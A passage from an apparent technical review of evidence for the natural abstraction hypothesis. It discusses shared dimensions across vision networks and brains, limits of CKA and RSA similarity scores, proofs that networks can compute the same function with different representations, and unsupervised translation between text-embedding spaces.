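The comparisons so far have been between artificial networks, which engineers design and train in broadly similar ways. Human brains have a different structure and learn differently, so shared engineering is a less likely explanation when brains and networks match. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the features vision networks share are also the ones that best match human brain activity. Some readers count this among the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

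### Scoring one dimension at a time

Chen and Bonner didn't reduce each pair of networks to a single score. They split each layer's activations into principal components, which they call dimensions, and measured how well other networks could predict each one. For a dimension d and another network, they fitted a weighted sum of that network's activations to d on some of the photographs. They then used it to predict d on the remaining photographs, and computed the correlation r between the predicted and actual values. The universality of d is the median over all m of the other networks in its set:

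universality(d) = median(r₁, r₂, …, rₘ).

A dimension scores close to 1 if a linear readout can recover it from almost every other network, and close to 0 if it is found in only one network. Because r is a correlation, a dimension that accounts for little variance can score as high as one that accounts for a lot, which avoids one of the main problems with CKA. The pattern of scores stayed much the same when Chen and Bonner removed the penalty on large weights, and when they matched each dimension to a single unit instead of a weighted sum of units.

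Chen and Bonner measured each dimension's similarity to the brain in the same way, by predicting the dimension from brain activity and averaging the results over people. The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people looked at thousands of everyday photographs from COCO in an MRI scanner. The analysis used the 872 photographs that all eight people saw.

They examined four sets of networks. The last two columns give the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity, before and after adjusting for variance, which tends to be high in universal dimensions.

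| Networks | What differed | Dimensions | Correlation | Allowing for variance rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trained ResNet-18s | Random starting point | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 image classifiers | Architecture | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 trained ResNet-50s | Training task | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18s | Random weights | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The training tasks in the third set included naming objects, detecting how far an image had been rotated, and solving jigsaw puzzles. In all three trained sets, most dimensions scored near zero on both measures, and a small group scored high on both. Very few dimensions matched the brain without also appearing in other networks. We would expect more of them if brain-like features depended on a particular architecture or task.

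The untrained networks had the highest correlation, so the correlation alone isn't evidence that learning produces brain-like features. Random filters applied to the same photographs also produce shared dimensions, but these matched the brain much less closely than those of trained networks. In the last layer before the output, the most universal dimensions of the untrained networks emphasised features such as coarse gradients of light and dark. In the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions of that layer grouped photographs into people, animals, food and sports. Their RSA score against a language model's representation of the photographs' captions was 0.37, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.05 for the untrained networks.

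Chen and Bonner rebuilt each network's activations from only its ten most universal dimensions, then from only five, and recomputed an ordinary RSA score against the brain. The trained networks' scores rose slightly on average in both cases.

### From shared dimensions to redundant ones

These results appear to support all three parts of the hypothesis. Networks with different architectures and tasks learned the same dimensions, as the convergence claim predicts. The dimensions matched human brains and often corresponded to familiar categories, as human-compatibility predicts. Fewer than ten dimensions seemed to matter, which fits the idea of a low-dimensional summary. Chen and Bonner suggest that networks may be learning the true factors behind a scene, such as its objects and materials, or that the shared dimensions may just be an efficient way to encode natural images.

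The small number of dimensions is the weakest part of this case. RSA responds mainly to high-variance directions, and universal dimensions tend to have high variance, so ten of them can reproduce an RSA score even if networks and brains share many more. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, which Bonner co-wrote, finds that people's visual cortices share dimensions across nearly four orders of magnitude, and that methods focused on the most prominent dimensions miss most of them. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that two systems that classify objects can easily obtain a high RSA score, and notes that networks with high scores with the brain fail to explain the results of most psychological experiments on vision.

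The more important difficulty is that universality concerns several viewers of one photograph, while redundancy concerns several parts of the world. Every network and person in the study received the whole photograph, so they could share features that aren't redundant, like the cat in the garden. Chen and Bonner give a similar example. Networks trained to count the red pixels in an image would all share a dimension for that count, which would have little in common with ordinary networks or the brain. The count would also fail the redundancy condition, because someone who sees half of an image can't work out how many red pixels are in the other half.

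The method also discards the information needed to test for redundancy. Before computing the dimensions, Chen and Bonner kept only each feature's largest activation anywhere in the image. A feature that responds to dogs could therefore have the same value whether the dog was recognizable from only one corner of the photograph or from every part.

Many universal dimensions would probably pass a test of redundancy. For example, most parts of a photograph of a football match are enough to tell that it doesn't show a meal. But universality scores can't distinguish these dimensions from ones like the number of red pixels.

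### Photographs of many kinds of thing

A follow-up study comes closer to measuring redundancy. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. They summarised each model's table of similarities with 50 non-negative dimensions, then matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one. They defined a dimension's universality as its average agreement with its matches, corrected for chance.

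The highest universality was 0.54, compared with a typical agreement of 0.84 between repeated analyses of the same model. Mahner and colleagues asked people to label 1,059 representative dimensions by looking at the photographs that scored highest on each. People labeled 78% of the low-universality dimensions as neither semantic nor visual, which suggests that those dimensions had no clear meaning. Among the high-universality dimensions, 4% were labeled this way and 80% were labeled as at least partly semantic.

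The study also split each dimension's variance into two parts: variance between kinds of object and variance among the 12 photographs of each kind. About 78% of the variance was between kinds for the most universal tenth of dimensions, while about 71% was within kinds for the least universal tenth. Across all dimensions, the correlation between universality and the between-kinds share was 0.63.

This share roughly measures redundancy if we treat the 12 photographs of mugs, for example, as 12 parts of an environment. A dimension with all its variance between kinds would have the same value in all 12 photographs, so any one of them would determine it. The correlation of 0.63 is therefore some evidence that the dimensions networks share are also more redundant. But the photographs are grouped only because people call the objects in them by the same name, so the result shows that the shared dimensions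 follow human categories, which supports human-compatibility. It gives less support to the claim that physics supplies the summaries. Stronger support would require parts related by something other than a name, such as two views of the same mug.

Agreement is also easier to find when the stimuli include many kinds of object. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a study submitted to a competition at a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that CKA combines agreement about categories with agreement about individual stimuli. When the photographs span many categories, agreement about categories dominates, and the score mainly reflects the networks' shared ability to do the task.

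This effect can be large, as a simple example shows. Let c be a bit that distinguishes dogs from cars, and let a and b be two independent details of the picture. One network encodes (3c, a) and the other (3c, b). On all eight combinations of c, a and b, their CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. If we keep only the dogs, c is the same in every picture, so centring the activations removes it. The first network's activations then vary only with a and the second's only with b, so CKA falls to 0. As with the cat photographed only on sunny days, the score changes although the networks don't.

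*Dogs aren't Cars* made this kind of change with real vision models by using only photographs of dog breeds. The restricted set revealed disagreement between architectures that the wider set had concealed. The study says this restriction removes the categorical signal entirely, but breeds are categories too. The disagreement matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis only if it concerns redundant information. A dog's breed is probably redundant, because photographs of the dog from different sides each reveal it, whereas the exact position of its ears in one photograph is not. Even if the disagreement concerns breed, two networks with a low CKA could both encode it.

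The same study found that the models with the least capacity aligned most closely. Its explanation is that small models have no room for features of their own, so they represent only the signal that any competent classifier produces. In the example, two networks with room only for c would have a CKA of 1. This contrasts with Huh and colleagues' finding that more competent models were more alike, but it doesn't count against natural abstractions. Under the hypothesis, we would expect a learner with tight limits to keep the shared summary and drop private detail. But networks trained on the same labels would also keep whatever predicts those labels, whether or not it was redundant in the world.

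*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how scores depend on the stimulus set. Ciernik and colleagues computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, which included everyday objects, flowers, aircraft and medical images. Model pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another, with a correlation that averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets (standard deviation 0.124).

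A correlation of this size means that the ranking of pairs mostly carries over, even if the scores change. If every CKA fell by 0.3 on a new dataset, the correlation would still be 1. Ciernik and colleagues found that the scores often did change, especially for pairs in the middle of the range, and that aircraft and medical images gave rankings unlike those of most other datasets.

The training objective affected consistency more than architecture or model size did. Rankings were most stable among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least stable when image classifiers were compared with models trained on images and captions. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that networks learn particular categories from labels and captions, so their features transfer poorly to images without those categories. The effect of the objective can't be fully separated from that of the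 training data, because only the models trained with captions used the largest datasets.

Their results also complicate the explanation in *Dogs aren't Cars*. If CKA on a wide set of categories measured shared competence, two accurate models should have high CKA on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of accurate models with low CKA there, and only a weak relationship between CKA and the difference in accuracy, though the relationship was strong on datasets confined to one domain, such as flowers. The two studies may differ because Ciernik and colleagues included models trained without labels, which can separate the categories well even when differences between categories don't account for most of the variance in their representations. A score from one collection of photographs is poor evidence of how closely two networks agree in general.

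Chen and Bonner's main results come from one image collection, COCO. Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis on ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles, and the ranking of models by universality was largely the same, with a correlation of 0.81. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on tidy photographs with the object in the middle. But ObjectNet also contains many kinds of household object, so it doesn't test whether the agreement would hold within a single kind.

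### Learners under the same pressures

Even if networks agreed on every possible set of photographs, their agreement could come from how they learn. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from an online forum, compares this possibility to evolution. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar bodies because both needed to swim fast. That shape also depends on having a spine. Squid have no spine, and they look nothing like sharks even though they hunt in the same water. The post argues that learners also converge when they face similar environments and pressures, and that what they converge on may depend on features of the learners that nobody has noticed.

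On this view, convergence is real and useful but may disappear if the architecture, the objective or the strength of optimisation changes. According to the post, natural latents are one source of convergence, but convergence itself should not be treated as evidence that an abstraction is a feature of the world, since most of the evidence people cite would look the same if similar learners had merely arrived at similar solutions.

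Its main example is image classifiers. A classifier and a person both recognise an apple in an ordinary photograph, but adding a barely visible pattern of noise, optimised against the classifier, can make it confidently label the apple a toaster. The post contrasts this with a classifier by Fort and colleagues that processes each image at several resolutions and has to give consistent answers across them. According to the post, the changes that fool this classifier make sense to people. For instance, the change optimised to turn an elephant into a dinosaur colours it green and adds spikes. The post concludes that human-like visual concepts are convergent, but only for architectures with a constraint of this kind.

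That conclusion depends on how well the multi-resolution classifier holds up against stronger attacks. The simpler point about ordinary classifiers doesn't depend on this, and it shows that agreement on natural photographs can hide a large difference. It doesn't show that the classifier lacks the natural latent, because a variable is natural relative to a probability distribution, and images optimised to fool a classifier almost never occur in the distribution of ordinary photographs. Two learners can therefore determine the same variable on every photograph they are likely to see and still disagree on these images. But this is a serious limitation for alignment, because a designer who points an AI system at one of its own concepts may be asking it to optimise for that concept. The post raises this concern in particular about a language model's concept of goodness, which might agree with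 the human one in most situations and diverge when a system optimises for it.

In a reply, one commenter asks how abstractions that are features of the world could differ from those shared by learners under similar pressures. The commenter thinks the necessary pressures, to predict well and to use time and memory sparingly, are close to universal, and says the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting if convergence required more. Another commenter on the same post argues that the convergent evolution of wings and the physics of flight are parts of the same phenomenon, since wings would not keep evolving if the physics didn't allow flight.

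The comparison with wings shows that convergence needs some basis in the world, but not that the basis is redundancy. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an earlier post on the subject, illustrates the difference with a game. A player moves around a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels, flipping their colours, and scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A player with plenty of memory can learn a separate rule for every pixel, but one that has to use a short program will learn to distinguish the top half from the bottom half. If the scoring rule rewarded white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle, the short program would distinguish edge from middle.

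Each round begins with a random pattern. If the starting colours are independent, no part of the grid gives information about another, so the only natural latent over the pixels is a constant. Yet any number of players would converge on top and bottom because they share a scoring rule and have limited memory. This answers the commenter's question about how the two kinds of abstraction can differ.

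*Abstractions are not Natural* concludes that convergence requires similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals, and that a hypothesis with so many conditions is nearly trivial. A commenter on the paper replies that only a similar environment is essential. Different goals and constraints should still lead to the same abstractions if they reward general-purpose ability and the learner achieves it. Weaker learners would use only some of the natural abstractions, and would use the same ones if their goals were similar. The commenter adds that the hypothesis would be falsified if capable learners under different pressures did not converge. This argument does not apply to the players of the pixel game, who need very little ability. It also means that varying the learning pressures is a much better test than finding more similar networks that agree.

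Mahner and colleagues compared 25 vision networks that had the same architecture and training images but were trained on different tasks. All had low universality, and the kind of task explained about 60% of the differences between them. Networks that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and a network trained to remove noise from images had the least universal. This suggests that the goal matters, although a network may score low partly because it differs from the others in the comparison, many of which learned to recognise objects.

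Other comparisons in the study found no clear effect of architecture, the amount of training data, model size or accuracy. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. Some of these comparisons were too small to rule out a sizeable effect. For example, contrastive training gave much higher universality than other self-supervised methods, but with only ten networks the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

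The networks also share far more than a need for prediction and economy. In Chen and Bonner's set with different architectures, all 19 networks learned to sort the same photographs into the same categories. The nine networks with different tasks provide better evidence, because solving jigsaws requires no human labels, but they too learned from ImageNet. Chen and Bonner acknowledge this overlap in training images. In a preliminary analysis, they compared four networks trained separately on objects, complex scenes, faces and places, and again found strongly shared dimensions that matched the brain. Results from four networks with one architecture and one objective aren't conclusive, but they make it less likely that the shared dimensions come only from ImageNet.

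### Data on a human scale

A broader objection is that networks trained on any of these photograph collections might converge on a human view of the world instead of on the world's structure. Cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and people point them at conveniently sized things that interest them. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that produce them and chose what to measure.

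The brain recordings answer part of this objection. The eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset did not learn to see from ImageNet, and neither did the two macaques whose brain activity Mahner and colleagues examined. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting the macaques' activity (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out (0.76). When Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions in half, the more universal half predicted 42% of these judgements and the less universal half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Training data chosen by people can't explain the match with macaques. But macaques have eyes much like ours and live among objects of similar size, and people chose the test photographs.

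Data from other scales would be more informative. One example is the comparison of two laboratory assays of the same cells, and researchers have also reported convergence among models of molecules. These results suggest that convergence isn't confined to objects people can see and handle, although human instruments and theories also shaped those data. The broadest version of the objection applies to anything people could measure, so no experiment could answer it.

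The narrower claim that learners with different senses would form different abstractions is testable, and human history provides some evidence against it. The commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that people cannot see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, but came to use all three as abstractions when their capabilities grew. The commenter expects learners with very different sensors to need considerable ability before they converge.

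The definition of a natural latent also depends on scale, because it starts with an environment already divided into parts. Temperature is redundant over chunks of gas but not over single molecules, because one molecule's speed gives only a poor estimate of it. A learner that could observe only a few molecules would have no reason to form the concept. This limits which learners should converge on temperature, but it doesn't make temperature a human invention, because whether each large enough chunk determines the temperature depends on the gas.

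## Networks that compute the same function with different representations

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe prove that even very simple networks can compute the same function with different representations, and work out when networks that compute the same function must have similar ones. A low similarity score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two networks do different things, which matters when deciding whether a low score counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

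### Recoding the hidden layer

A two-layer linear network turns an input x into an output W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Its hidden layer is h = W₁x. Take any invertible matrix Q of the right size, replace W₁ by QW₁, and replace W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden layer becomes Qh, but the output stays the same, because

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁.

Suppose a network receives the eastern photograph of the garden as two numbers, s for the weather and u₁ for the cat, and has to report both. The simplest solution copies them at each layer, so the hidden layer is (s, u₁). Multiplying this layer by a matrix Q with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) changes the hidden units to 2s + u₁ and s + u₁. The new readout applies Q⁻¹, which has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). It recovers the weather by subtracting the second unit from the first, and the cat by doubling the second unit and subtracting the first.

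| Photograph | Original hidden layer | Recoded hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, cat | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Sunny, no cat | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Dull, cat | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Dull, no cat | (−1, −1) | (−3, −2) |

In the original network, a sunny day without the cat and a dull day with it are as far apart as any two photographs, since they differ in both respects. After the recoding, they are the closest pair. The RSA score between the two networks, using Euclidean distances and ranks, is exactly 0. Their CKA is 0.72, close to the lower limit of 0.71 for any Q in this example. Two recoded networks can differ more. Changing the sign of each off-diagonal 1 in Q gives a third network, with hidden units 2s − u₁ and u₁ − s, which still gives the same output as the other two for every input. Its CKA with the second network is 11/47, or 0.23.

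Braun and colleagues gave a network 16 items, such as a pea, each encoded as random numbers. The network had to report where each item belongs in a hierarchy. For example, a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal. They found weights that solve the task and make the table of hidden activations, 16 units by 16 items, look like a picture of an elephant. The similarities between items in this layer don't reflect the hierarchy.

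A hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the readout ignores them or cancels them out. In simulations where networks took a random walk among the solutions to a task, RSA scores between networks fluctuated unpredictably, even when the networks computed the same function. A linear readout fitted to the hidden layer at the start of the walk soon stopped working.

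The proofs cover every solution that minimises the squared error, however the network reached it, but only for two-layer linear networks whose hidden layer is wide enough. Nobody can yet describe all the solutions of a typical non-linear network, so Braun and colleagues altered a trained one that had 1,024 hidden units and classified handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image, although its exact outputs changed. Other changes, such as adding units with no outgoing weights, preserved the outputs exactly and could still remove the task's structure from the similarity table.

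### Why economical networks look alike

Trained networks rarely resemble elephants, and one reason may be cost. Weight decay, a common penalty in training, favours a small total of squared weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖². For the garden network, this total is 4 before the first recoding and 14 after it. For any Q, it is the sum of

σ² + 1/σ²

over the factors σ by which Q stretches space along perpendicular directions. Each term is at least 2, and equals 2 only when σ is 1. The only recodings that add no cost are therefore rotations and reflections, which leave the distances between stimuli unchanged. All the cheapest networks have the same similarity table, and both CKA and RSA between any two of them are 1.

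Braun and colleagues prove the general version: when the sum of squared weights is as small as possible, the training data determine the similarity table. The same is true when a network minimises ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², where H is its table of hidden activations and W₂ is its readout weights. But in the hierarchy task, penalising activations and readout weights gave similarities that followed the hierarchy, while penalising all the weights gave a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each minimising one of these quantities, and still have a similarity score below 1.

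They then looked for practical advantages that would push a network towards these solutions, and found one in tolerance of noisy weights. Large hidden activations amplify random errors in W₂, and large readout weights amplify random errors in W₁. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is lowest exactly when ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² is lowest. If every weight in the garden network has a small random error of the same typical size, the recoded network's outputs have 3.5 times the expected squared error of the original's. Tolerance of noisy inputs and accuracy on new data don't favour these solutions, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which Q doesn't change.

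Braun and colleagues found similar behavior in the digit classifier when they rescaled its hidden units, duplicated them, added useless ones, or added input weights for patterns that never occur in the training images. None of these changes raised the test error when there was almost no noise. Input noise harmed only the networks with the extra input weights. Weight noise harmed the other three kinds, though duplicated units suffered less because their errors partly averaged out.

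Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may share representations because both benefit from tolerating noise in their own parameters. This explanation requires no redundancy in the environment. The calculation for the garden used only the eastern photograph. If the photographer had taken the western one on an unrelated day, the weather would no longer be redundant across the pair, but the networks that best tolerate parameter noise would still have a CKA of 1.

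### Noise in the training process

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adds noise because it computes each weight adjustment from only a small batch of examples. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study how this noise affects linear networks placed between fixed, invertible layers. To a first approximation, the noise and the finite size of each adjustment act like a penalty on the average square of the gradient, which determines how large the adjustments are. Almost none of the weight settings with the lowest loss give matching representations, but this penalty selects the ones that do.

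In Ziyin and Chuang's model, two networks of different widths and depths end up with the same representation in every hidden layer, apart from a rotation and an overall scale. This holds even when each network receives the inputs through a different invertible linear transformation. They point out that this mechanism differs from the three that Huh and colleagues proposed: greater capacity, a bias towards simplicity and training on many tasks.

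Weight decay breaks the result, because minimising the weights alone makes a representation depend on the form in which the input arrives, as *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) proves. Suppose one network receives (16s, u₁), another receives (s, 16u₁), and both must output (s, u₁). The solution with the smallest weights divides the rescaling equally between the two layers, so the hidden layers are (4s, u₁) and (s, 4u₁), and their CKA is 32/257, or 0.12. A penalty on activations and readout weights would give both networks the hidden layer (s, u₁), up to rotation and scale, and a CKA of 1. The gradient penalty would do the same if both labels were equally noisy.

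This difference matters for learners with different senses, which may receive the same variable at very different strengths. Both networks in the example encode the weather perfectly, and whether their geometries match depends only on the kind of economy.

Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on differently transformed images of digits and found close alignment between every pair of layers, even in non-linear networks. The proof covers only linear networks, and Ziyin and Chuang list several further conditions under which it would not hold. One is that the labels depend on features in each network's input that the other network's input lacks, which is consistent with the falling scores that Tjandrasuwita and colleagues observed.

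### Similar predictions from dissimilar networks

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a family of models that includes most language models and many image classifiers. Each model gives a label or next word y the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where f(x) is the last-layer vector for the input x, g(y) is a vector for the label, and the sum runs over all labels y′. Earlier work had shown that if two such models assign exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span spaces of the same dimension, then one model's f is an invertible linear recoding of the other's. Exact agreement therefore leaves the last layer with the same freedom as Q. The information has to match, but the geometry doesn't.

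Separately trained models almost never agree exactly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that near-agreement guarantees very little about their representations when it is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which standard training reduces. The divergence weights each label by its probability, so even large disagreements about unlikely labels can add little to it. Suppose two models are both 99.9% sure that a picture shows a truck. One gives "automobile" a chance of one in a thousand and "ship" one in a million, and the other reverses these. The divergence is only about 0.01 bits. But the last-layer geometry depends on the ratios between probabilities, and the ratio of "automobile" to "ship" differs between the models by a factor of a million.

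The proof uses this gap to construct two models. In the first, each label's vector points in its own direction, and the inputs for that label form a cluster around it. In the second, the same directions are shuffled among the labels, and the clusters move with them. Both models give the right label the highest probability, but each cluster has new neighbours, and for some shuffles no linear transformation maps one arrangement to the other. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident without moving the clusters. In a simulated pair, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when the representations are related by an invertible linear transformation, stayed at about 0.001.

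Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance that, when small enough, does guarantee similar representations. It compares the models' log-probabilities after rescaling them, and measures how much the differences vary across inputs and across labels. Because it uses logarithms, it counts disagreements about very unlikely labels. If this distance is at most ε, a dissimilarity score between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The score can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). For 1,000 dimensions, ε must be below 0.0005, which separately trained models are unlikely to achieve.

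To see whether the problem occurs in practice, they trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional last layer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Two classifiers had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. However, the divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well without making nearly equal predictions. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes. On synthetic data, wider networks made closer predictions and had more similar representations, so the problem may be smaller in large models.

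A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance: the root-mean-square difference between the models' logits, the values f(x) · g(y) before conversion to probabilities. A small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation, provided that the logits vary enough in every dimension. The Kullback–Leibler divergence limits the logit distance only if no probability falls below some minimum τ, and then

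(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) · divergence.

For a language model with 50,000 possible next words, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

The follow-up also tested how this affects distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher had learned to recognise 33 classes of bird and 33 attributes, such as crest colour, in generated images.

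| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of a linear readout of attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student matching probabilities (Kullback–Leibler) | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student matching logits (absolute error) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student matching logits (squared error) | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would identify the attribute 3% of the time. The student that matched probabilities was the best at naming birds, but a linear readout could recover almost nothing about the birds' attributes from its representation. In this case, the low similarity score accompanied a real difference in the information available to a linear readout. An invertible linear recoding would have preserved that information.

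### What a low score can refute

The two agents in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also make the same predictions, but their representations can differ more than those of the models in Nielsen and colleagues' family. In the garden, one agent might keep only the weather while another keeps the whole eastern photograph. If their representations are (s) and (s, 3u₁), CKA is 0.11, even though the agents satisfy every assumption of the theory and share its natural latent. Low scores are therefore compatible with the hypothesis, and sometimes we should expect them if it is true.

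The result for exactly matching probabilities follows from the mathematical form of the models and applies to the whole last layer, including private detail, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee follows from the structure of the environment and applies only to the natural latent. Their guarantee also assumes that the agents' predictions about the parts agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues' results are a reason to examine that assumption. Small disagreements about rare events should matter less here, though, because Wentworth and Lorell measure missing information in average bits, to which rare events contribute little.

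A low CKA or RSA score thus can't refute a shared natural latent, because an invertible recoding can change the geometry while keeping all the information. A low mean canonical correlation is stronger evidence of a difference because it rules out a linear recoding of the whole layer, but the two networks could still share a variable. If they share only one dimension out of ten, the mean is 0.1, and that dimension could be the natural latent.

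To get evidence against a shared latent variable, a researcher has to specify the variable and then fail to recover it from one of the networks. The bird attributes are an example, although a non-linear decoder might have recovered them. Low similarity scores do count directly against the strict form of the Platonic hypothesis, because it is a claim about the geometry of representations.

In practice, representational geometry and behaviour are more closely related than the proofs require. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni et al., 2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets to test whether models with similar representations also made similar decisions and mistakes. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance tracked behaviour best. Linear predictivity, the accuracy with which a weighted sum of one network's units predicts another's,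 tracked it only moderately. But the decisions came from new linear readouts trained on each model's activations, so the study tested what a readout could do with a representation more than how the rest of the network used it.

### Economy as part of the hypothesis

Someone who accepts the natural abstraction hypothesis could reply that pressures toward economy and noise tolerance lead learners to natural abstractions, and so don't compete with the hypothesis as explanations. Wentworth and Lorell suggest something close to this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the dependence between parts, so a system that predicts some observations from others through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that every part determines, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. A commenter on the convergent abstraction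 hypothesis considered such pressures close to universal.

The garden example supports much of this reply. Suppose a linear network has to predict the western photograph from the eastern one. It can predict the weather perfectly and the bicycle not at all. The network with the smallest total of squared weights represents only the weather, s, in its hidden layer. Networks with larger totals may also represent the cat, so minimizing the total removes this private detail. Redundancy can also reduce the weights needed to represent a variable. A network that receives both photographs can take half of the weather signal from each, which lowers the smallest possible total of squared weights from 2 to 1.41. Averaging the two readings also halves the variance from independent input noise. The cat gets neither advantage because it appears in only one photograph.

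When the task is to produce a label, though, the most economical network keeps only the information that predicts the label. If the task is to report whether a photograph shows a cat, the network keeps information about the cat and discards information about the weather, regardless of which photographs it receives.

An experimenter could separate the two readings by varying redundancy and economy independently. In an environment with no redundancy, any increase in similarity as weight noise rises must come from economy, which gives a baseline. The experimenter would then make one of two variables redundant, keeping the pressures the same and making the task require both variables equally. If redundancy matters, networks with too little capacity for both variables should keep the redundant one more often. They should do so under weight decay, gradient noise and narrow layers, even where these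 pressures produce different geometries and CKA is low. If economy under a shared task is the whole explanation, which variable the networks keep should depend on how much the task requires each one, regardless of which is redundant.

The networks that Tjandrasuwita and colleagues trained on separate inputs provide part of this comparison, because the similarity between the networks changed with the label while the redundancy of the inputs probably stayed the same.

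## Translating, stitching and intervening across networks

Besides computing similarity scores, which leaves both networks unchanged, researchers can move a representation from one network into another and check what still works. Translation converts one network's activations into those the other would have produced, to test whether the two share information. Stitching feeds the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers. An intervention changes a single variable and checks for a predicted change in the output. Stitching and interventions are meant to test whether the networks also use the shared information in the same way.

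### Translating text without matched examples

A text encoder turns a passage of text into one vector, called its embedding. When two encoders built on different base models embed the same passage, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is about zero, so they can't be compared directly. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate one encoder's embeddings into another's without paired examples. It trains on a million passages embedded by the first encoder and a million different passages embedded by the second.

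Training reduces four losses:

- The adversarial loss is high when another network can tell translated embeddings from genuine ones.
- The reconstruction loss is high when an embedding changes after passing through vec2vec and back into its own space.
- The cycle-consistency loss is high when an embedding changes after translation into the other space and back again. If F₁ translates from the first space to the second and F₂ translates back, this loss is the average of ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², plus the same quantity for the opposite round trip.
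- The vector space preservation loss is high when translation changes the inner products between texts.

For one pair of encoders, removing either of the last two losses, or part of the adversarial loss, reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

To test the translator, Jha and colleagues embedded new texts with both encoders. They translated each embedding from the first encoder and checked whether the closest embedding from the second encoder belonged to the same text. The table gives the range of correct matches across 20 combinations of encoders.

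| New texts | Different base models | Same base model |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions and Wikipedia answers (8,192 candidates) | 82–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets (800 candidates) | 53–100% | 91–100% |
| Medical records (8,192 candidates) | 1–60% | 46–100% |

Random guessing among 8,192 candidates would succeed about 0.01% of the time. The six combinations with the same base model are weak evidence, because their embeddings matched at least 99% of the time on the first set of texts without any translation. The other 14 are much better evidence. Matching was poorer when one encoder was CLIP's, which learned from images and captions. In those cases, between 0% and 72% of texts matched, depending on the other encoder and the direction of translation.

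The translated embeddings also kept some of the texts' meaning. For encoders with different base models, Jha and colleagues could pick a tweet's topic from 19 options about as accurately from translated embeddings (24–37%) as from genuine ones (24–34%). But for medical records, a correct disease was among the ten best guesses for only 9–36% of records, compared with 76–100% for genuine embeddings. They also reconstructed 50 company emails from their translated embeddings. A language model classified the reconstructions as revealing information about up to 80% of the emails for the best pairs of encoders.

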